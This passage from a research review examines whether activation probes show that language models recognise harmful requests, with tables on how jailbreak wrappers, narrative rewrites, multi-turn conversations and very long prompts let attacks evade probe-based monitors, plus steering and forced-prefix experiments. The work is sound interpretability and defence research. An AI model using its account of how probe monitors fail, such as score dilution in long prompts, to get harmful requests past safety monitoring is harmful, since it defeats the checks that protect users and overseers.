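| Classify as "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

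On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels and the real ones were equivalent to within two points in a statistical test. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the categories are. Naming the real categories helped mainly at a strict threshold that allows 1% false positives.

Asking for a classification by length lowered the AUC on Llama, while even an unrelated fact raised it on Gemma. Qwen gained little, partly because its AUC was already high. The instruction with the real labels raised the AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

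The instruction changes what the probe measures because the model is now preparing to output a label. After the probe reads the activation, the system discards the computation on the added text and the model answers the user without the instruction, so the activation plays no part in producing the answer. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures harmfulness.

Both authors work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, as does the earlier hold-out study's author. The company stands to gain if cheap monitors outperform existing products, so independent replication of such claims would be particularly useful. The earlier study's main finding is less suspect on these grounds because it shows that the author's own probes do worse than standard tests suggest. Fomin released the code, and the attack and harmless datasets were already public.

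### From training to use in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested whether their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash would work on kinds of prompts that a deployed system might receive but that were missing from the probes' training data. That data included short attacks and conversations that became malicious over several turns, but no published jailbreaks, automatically rewritten attacks or very long prompts. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

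The table compares three classifiers by the share of attacks they missed. The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. The probe the researchers selected for further work weights the tokens, averages their scores over windows of ten and takes the highest result. The last column is Gemini itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Attacks in the test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
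|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| The same requests in published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Conversations over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The researchers applied the published jailbreaks to the same short requests, which isolates the effect of the wrapper. The linear probe missed five times as many requests once they were wrapped.

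Much of this loss may come from averaging. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 4 if the prompt contains only the request, but −0.95 if the prompt has 5,000 tokens. The very long prompts in this test had up to about a million tokens. When Kramár and colleagues instead took the highest value of a moving average of the linear scores, the probe missed only 3.0% of the jailbreaks. However, it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the selected probe.

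The selected probe missed fewer cyberattack requests when they were wrapped in jailbreaks than when they were plain. There is no obvious reason why a jailbreak would make these requests easier to recognise, so the probe may be reacting to the wrapper, or it may have more tokens on which to fire. Testing harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would show how much of the improvement came from the wrapper, but the test set contained none.

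The probe's design solved the long-prompt problem fairly well, even with training only on short prompts. Training on long prompts gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much. No comparable fix was found for the rewritten attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story that contained the attack. An automated grader checked that the model's answer to each story was harmful. By the grader's judgement, the model had therefore complied with these prompts, which makes the detection rate close to a recognition rate. The linear probe detected 52% of them and the selected probe detected 58%. These figures cover only cyberattacks, and there is no comparison with harmless stories written in the same way.

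## What probe accuracy shows about what the model knows

If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests inside a wrapper that was absent from the probe's training data, and fires on most of the requests that the model obeys, then harm is decodable from the model's activations. Concluding that the model knew the request was harmful, as researchers often do, requires a different kind of evidence, because activations can carry information that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

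### The prompt already contains the information

A model computes its activations from the prompt using fixed weights. If x is the prompt, h the activation and Y the label "harmful" or "harmless", then h = f(x), and a basic result called the data-processing inequality gives:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the prompts are harmful, the label carries 1 bit of information. A careful reader can usually tell whether a plain request is harmful, so the prompt already contains nearly all of that bit, and no layer can contain more information about the label than the prompt does.

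The layers can, however, change how easily a simple classifier extracts the information. Take four requests that combine a verb (v = 1 for "start", −1 for "stop") with an object (o = 1 for a house fire, −1 for a patient's treatment):

| Request | v | o | v × o | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a house fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Stop a patient's treatment | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Stop a house fire | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |
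| Start a patient's treatment | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |

A linear probe on v and o alone gives the score w₁v + w₂o + b. The two harmful scores add up to 2b, and so do the two harmless ones. So the harmful scores can't both be positive while the harmless scores are both negative, and the probe can't classify all four cases correctly. If a layer has computed the product v × o, a probe that puts all its weight on the product succeeds, even though the information about harm is 1 bit with or without the product.

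If a probe succeeds where a word classifier fails, that is evidence that the network has combined the words in a way that helps predict the label, but not that it has recognised the request as harmful. Even a network with random weights combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and some of those combinations may match the label by chance.

The jailbreak test looks only at prompts the model obeys. If a probe fires on all of them, that does not show that the harm signal was lost between the activation and the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample that also applies to refusal. Suppose the model picks the higher-scoring of two options. "Comply" always scores 0, while "refuse" scores −1 on harmful prompts and −2 on harmless ones. The model complies every time, and a probe can identify every harmful prompt, but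 so can anyone who looks at the score for "refuse". The harm signal raised that score, but not enough to change the answer.

A harmfulness probe can fire on a jailbroken request whether the model ignored the harm or something else outweighed it. Researchers can compare these explanations by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, on a task unrelated to harm, in which the model had to recall which item went with which name. On 193 errors late in training, they detected no advantage for the decoder that used the activations. The sample was small, and a better decoder might have found a difference.

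### Control tasks and irrelevant features

A probe's accuracy also depends on how flexible the probe is. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. In a harmfulness study, a researcher could assign each topic to group A or group B by coin toss, train a probe to predict the group, and test it on new prompts about the same topics. The *selectivity* is the accuracy on harm minus the accuracy on the coin-toss labels. If the probe scores 95% on harm, its selectivity is 40 points when it scores 55% on the coin-toss labels, but only 3 points when it scores 92%, in which case most of its success could come from memorising topics.

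Good selectivity does not show that the model uses the information a probe decodes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) summarises Belinkov's 2022 review of probing as treating decodability, selectivity and causal relevance as separate properties. A single probe result does not establish all three.

A control task also can't detect a probe that tracks harm together with some irrelevant feature. Klein (2026) proves with a short example in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that AUC can't either. Let T be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and let N be 1 for prompts with alarming wording and 0 for the rest. One probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.6N.

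| Prompt | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmful, neutral wording | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless, neutral wording | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so both have an AUC of 1. An attack that rewords the request could lower the second probe's score without affecting the first probe's score, as in the earlier worked example on style.

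Klein measured how much probes respond to a correlated feature, using sentiment and occupation instead of harm. In one task, probes judged whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. Opinions of the service and the food agreed in 90% of the training data, and the test reviews were edited to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUCs, this edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two classes. Another task was to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Changing only the person's gender moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 9% to 42% of the distance between its two classes.

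The training data caused most of this. Writing in the first person is almost unrelated to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but probes came to depend on it when the training sample linked the two, and the effect mostly disappeared when the sample did not. As a placebo, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which changed neither the target nor the irrelevant feature, and the typical shift was only 1% to 6%. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites of harmful requests resemble these edits, but their study had no such placebo.

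AUC was a poor guide to which probes to trust. Across the settings, its rank correlation with sensitivity to the irrelevant feature ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Choosing the probe using examples where the target and the irrelevant feature disagreed worked better, and lowered AUC by at most 0.012 on average. For harm, such examples would be harmful requests in neutral words and harmless requests in alarming ones. The study used language models to check most of the edits, and agreement between their judgments was only poor to moderate.

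### Probes trained on models that are not yet chat assistants

Base models offer a useful test of what "recognising harm" means. Tsatsos applied the probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by *distillation*. Distillation here means further training on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The table gives the AUCs on XSTest and the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base and chat models.

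| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on distilled model | Same probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe | Rotation, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

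The old probes worked about as well on the successor models as on the models they were trained on, with performance on OR-Bench changing by between −0.015 and 0.053. Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction by 30° to 35°, but the probes lost less of the separation between harmful and harmless activations than that angle suggests. If the two sets of activations formed equal round clouds, a probe 35° out of line would keep cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation. In the distilled Llama model, the probe kept 88%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to its weights and so did not affect its scores.

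To test whether distillation had affected the harm direction in particular, Tsatsos adapted the idea of control tasks. He built 38 more directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt began with "How" or was longer than average. These rotated about as much as the harm direction, so distillation had neither protected nor damaged it more than the others.

Most of what a probe detects in a chat model is therefore already present before the model is trained as an assistant. This makes sense because text about crime continues differently from text about cooking, and a model needs to tell them apart to predict text well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) similarly argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system trained only to predict the next word can still track the truth as a means to that end, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet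 humans track some truths.

The base model recognises harm in a weak sense, since its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when both contain the same alarming words. The claim that a jailbroken model "recognised the harm and complied anyway" suggests that the model also treated the harm as a reason to refuse, and that the attack overcame that reason. This stronger sense of recognition is the one that matters for jailbreaks, but the AUC can't be evidence for it, because a model with no tendency to refuse harmful requests could produce the same AUC.

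Base models may not be free of refusal, which would weaken the comparison with chat models. Tsatsos cites earlier work that found refusal-related structure in base models. The comparison is also limited because the study did not measure behaviour and gave the chat models prompts without their usual template. Chat training may still connect an existing harm signal to refusal, in which case the signal would mean something different in the chat model even though the probe's score was the same. Finding such a connection requires a causal test.

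### Changing the activations

In a causal test, researchers change the activations and observe whether the behaviour changes. The most common method is *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction, at its full length, to every token of harmless requests. At the best layer, Llama 3 then refused 94% of them, compared with 100% when the refusal direction was added instead. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

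That experiment can't show whether the harmfulness direction represents harm or refusal, because adding either should make the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply-inversion task*, in which the two concepts predict opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so recognising harm required an agreeable word, while a refusal-like word meant that the request was safe.

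| Request | Direction added | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Harmful | Refusal, reversed | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, and the refusal direction generally did not. The main results are for Qwen2, but the other models behaved similarly. This result is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal direction. A direction that only encouraged refusal would not produce "Certainly", and one that only encouraged agreement would not make the model refuse ordinary harmless requests.

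The size of the effect is hard to judge because the main comparison was with the refusal direction and not with random directions of the same length, which would show how often any large change flips the answer. Random disruption does seem unlikely to flip the answers for harmless requests one way and those for harmful requests the other. The direction could also represent alarming content more loosely, since that would probably lead the model to answer "Certainly" too. Most importantly, the question tells the model to consider harm, which the user of a jailbreak doesn't do, so the result shows only that the direction affects the model's judgement when someone asks for one.

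#### Restoring the harm direction during an attack

Kwon tested the harm direction during an attack. Forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin its replies with "Sure, here is" had cut its refusals of harmful requests to a few per cent. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations of the forced words and the tokens that followed, and counted how often the model went back to refusing. For comparison, Kwon did the same with 24 random directions of the same length, all at right angles to the harm direction.

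| Change made during the answer | Harmful requests refused | Control | Refused with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm direction added, layer 12 | 48% | Random directions | 14% |
| Same, direction computed from separate prompts | 42% | Random directions | 13% |
| Harm direction added more strongly, layer 8 | 33% | Random directions | 16% |
| First answer activation replaced by the average for harmful prompts | 100% | Average for harmless prompts | 100% |
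| Difference between refusing and complying states added | 74% | Random direction | 0% |

In the main test, the harm direction restored refusal 34 percentage points more often than the random directions did (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). The model refused 12% of harmless requests given the same treatment. So the direction affects refusal, at least when a researcher adds it to the answer.

The random control directions averaged 14%, but individual ones ranged from 0% to 60%, and the highest beat the harm direction's 48%. A study with only one random control could therefore have found the harm direction to be much better than random or worse. The fourth row would have looked like the strongest result in the paper if Kwon had not repeated it with harmless activations. Replacing the whole activation disrupts the forced opening, and the model then returns to refusing, regardless of what the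 replacement contains.

The effect also depended on where Kwon added the harm direction. Adding it to only the first half of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout, and adding it to the second half did almost nothing. When Kwon added it to the prompt as well as the answer, refusals of harmful requests rose to 58%, but refusals of harmless ones rose to 40%. With a long opening that promised a detailed step-by-step guide, the direction restored refusal in only 6% to 12% of cases. Adding the full difference between the model's refusing and complying states worked much better (last row of the table), which suggests that the harm direction was only partly effective because it makes up only part of what separates those states.

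Kwon also blocked the first few answer tokens from attending to the forced opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the same amount of attention was blocked elsewhere. In the base model, which has no safety training, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, with no change in the control. The forced opening therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, without needing a special mechanism that suppresses a warning. Safety training also contributed, because the chat model shifted about eight times as much probability towards refusal words as the base model did. It is therefore misleading to say that the model knew and chose to comply.

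#### A truth probe whose weights are a poor guide

Steering shows how adding a direction affects a model, but not whether the model normally relies on that direction. Removing the direction is a closer test, which Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried with a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

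Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

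| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's weights | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The small overlap is easy to overstate because the second ranking is a poor predictor of which features drive behaviour. Removing its top 16 features changed only 5.4% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen by how much each actually contributed to the probe's score changed 17.6%, almost as much as removing the whole direction. So this probe's direction did affect behaviour, but the probe's weights alone did not reveal how. The study covers one model, one layer and a task about truth. Removing the shared features changed answers mostly from "True" to "False" and didn't make the model more honest.

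The equivalent test for jailbreaks would remove the harm direction from the model's activations on plain requests that it refuses. If this reduced refusals much more than removing random directions did, and the model still answered harmless requests properly, that would be evidence that refusal normally depends on the harm direction.

### Conditions for crediting a model with a belief

Philosophers have tried to say what an internal state needs, beyond carrying information, to count as a representation. Information in this sense is common. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire without being about anything. Unlike information, a representation can be false, because its function is to stand for something and it may perform that function badly.

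Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss belief in the truth of statements, but the requirements can be adapted to harmfulness.

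A representation is accurate if it is correct where the model could be expected to be correct. Harmfulness probes do well on familiar kinds of plain request and unevenly on new kinds. Accuracy is harder to judge for harmfulness than for a fact such as Paris being in France, because the line between harmful and acceptable requests depends partly on a rating policy. When a probe disagrees with the label on a borderline prompt, the disagreement may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake.

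Coherence requires the representation to respect logical relations. For example, a statement and its negation should receive opposite verdicts. The nearest equivalent for harm is that a paraphrase should score the same as the original request, and a request to commit a crime should score higher than a request to prevent one. Wang and colleagues' probes failed a version of this test, because rewording alone changed their verdicts on harmless requests. This failure may reflect the probes' training data more than the models, and probes trained on matched prompts might do better.

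Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. Shah and colleagues found nearly the same direction for 55 kinds of harm, though differences between their datasets could explain the similarity. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. A model might have several related signals instead of one concept of harm, and a single probe would then be a rough average of them.

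A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model meets the requirement of using the information the probe detects. The steering experiments support such use, within the limits described above, and so does behaviour on plain requests. Kwon compared refusals by SmolLM2, which refuses often enough to measure but not every time. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. Refusal in that model therefore follows harm much more closely than vocabulary, but these figures don't show whether it depends on the direction the probe found.

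Harding's 2023 account of representation in language processing has a different third condition. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes it, the account requires that activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that it be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The third condition is meant to let a representation explain failures as well as successes. The paper accepts conditions similar to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing by itself.

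Looking for misrepresentation is a good test even if it is not part of the definition, because finding it would show that the model acted on a mistaken view of harm. Refusals of harmless requests are not examples of this, because Zhao and colleagues found low harmfulness scores on those prompts. Persuasion attacks are a better candidate, since some of the prompts scored on the harmless side and the model complied. To confirm that the mistaken view caused the compliance, a researcher could add the harm direction back on persuasive prompts and check that the model refuses the harmful ones but still answers the harmless ones, and that random directions do not have the same effect.

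On this evidence, the harmfulness signal in a chat model partly meets the use condition and meets the other conditions unevenly. That counts for something, but it falls well short of what people usually mean by knowing that a request is harmful.

### Rival explanations of a firing probe

Every explanation in the table below predicts that the probe fires on a jailbroken request that the model obeys.

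| Why the probe may fire | Check |
|---|---|
| It responds to wording or topic | Edit only the wording, and compare with placebo edits |
| It is flexible enough to fit almost any labels | Train the same probe on a control task |
| It responds to the wrapper | Put harmless requests in the same wrapper |
| It detects refusal | Score harmful requests the model obeys and harmless ones it refuses, both without an attack |
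| The attack comes after the token it reads | Read a token that the attack can change |
| It detects what the model is about to write | Train a second probe to predict the next words at the same token |
| Harm is decodable but has no effect on the answer | Add or remove the direction, with many random directions for comparison |
| The model represents harm and acts on that representation | All the checks above give the expected results |

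The sixth explanation matters most for readings taken during the answer. Han and colleagues studied models that reason in writing before choosing among several candidate answers. They read the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained one classifier to predict the candidate about to be mentioned and another of the same kind to predict the eventual answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second only 22.1%, where guessing would give 18.6%. A probe meant to detect the model's decision at that point would have mostly detected the word the model was about to write. With a different model, task and classifier, the eventual answer was easier to decode than the next mention, but the study doesn't establish which change reversed the result.

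The result of a harmfulness probe on a half-written answer is ambiguous in the same way, because the activation may reflect the dangerous words the model is about to produce.

### Rival explanations of a silent probe

A probe may fail to flag a jailbroken request because the attack hid the harm from the model, but there are other possible explanations.

| Why the probe may be silent | Check |
|---|---|
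| It also misses this request without the attack | Score the plain version |
| The attack lowered every score | Compare harmful and harmless requests inside the same wrapper |
| The harm is decodable at another token | Read the end of the request itself, with harmless requests as a control |
| The harm lies along another direction, or a curved boundary | Train new linear and non-linear probes on attacked prompts |
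| The harm is spread over several layers | Train a probe on several layers together |
| The probe detects refusal, and the model is about to comply | Score plain harmful requests that the model obeys |
| The rewritten request really is less harmful | Ask people to rate it without seeing the original |
| The model did not work out what the request was for | All the checks above fail to find the harm, and the model can't identify the request's purpose when asked |

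The fourth and fifth rows concern assumptions built into the method. A linear probe on one layer works only if the model represents harm along a single direction there. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, lists several ways this can fail. A model may not represent a concept linearly, its representation may change with the context or over the course of a text, and it may represent the same concept in more than one way. CodeAttack may be such a case.

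If new probes also find no harm signal, the researcher still has to show that they could have detected one. Han and colleagues tested their classifier by adding an artificial trace of the final answer to the activations, and it recovered the trace at a tenth of the full strength. A jailbreak study could add a weak harm signal to the activations for half of a set of wrapped harmless requests and train a probe to tell the halves apart. If the probe can't, its failure to find a signal in real attacks is little evidence that the model doesn't recognise them. Success would show that the probe can detect that particular signal, though the model's own signal might take a form that the probe still can't detect.

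Some of Han and colleagues' probes also failed to train reliably, but they don't count those failures as evidence that the information was absent. The same caution applies when a harmfulness probe trained on a few dozen attacked prompts fails.

In the last row, a correct answer shows only that the model can identify the harm when asked. A wrong answer is more informative, particularly for a cipher or an encoding, where it most likely means the model couldn't read the request.
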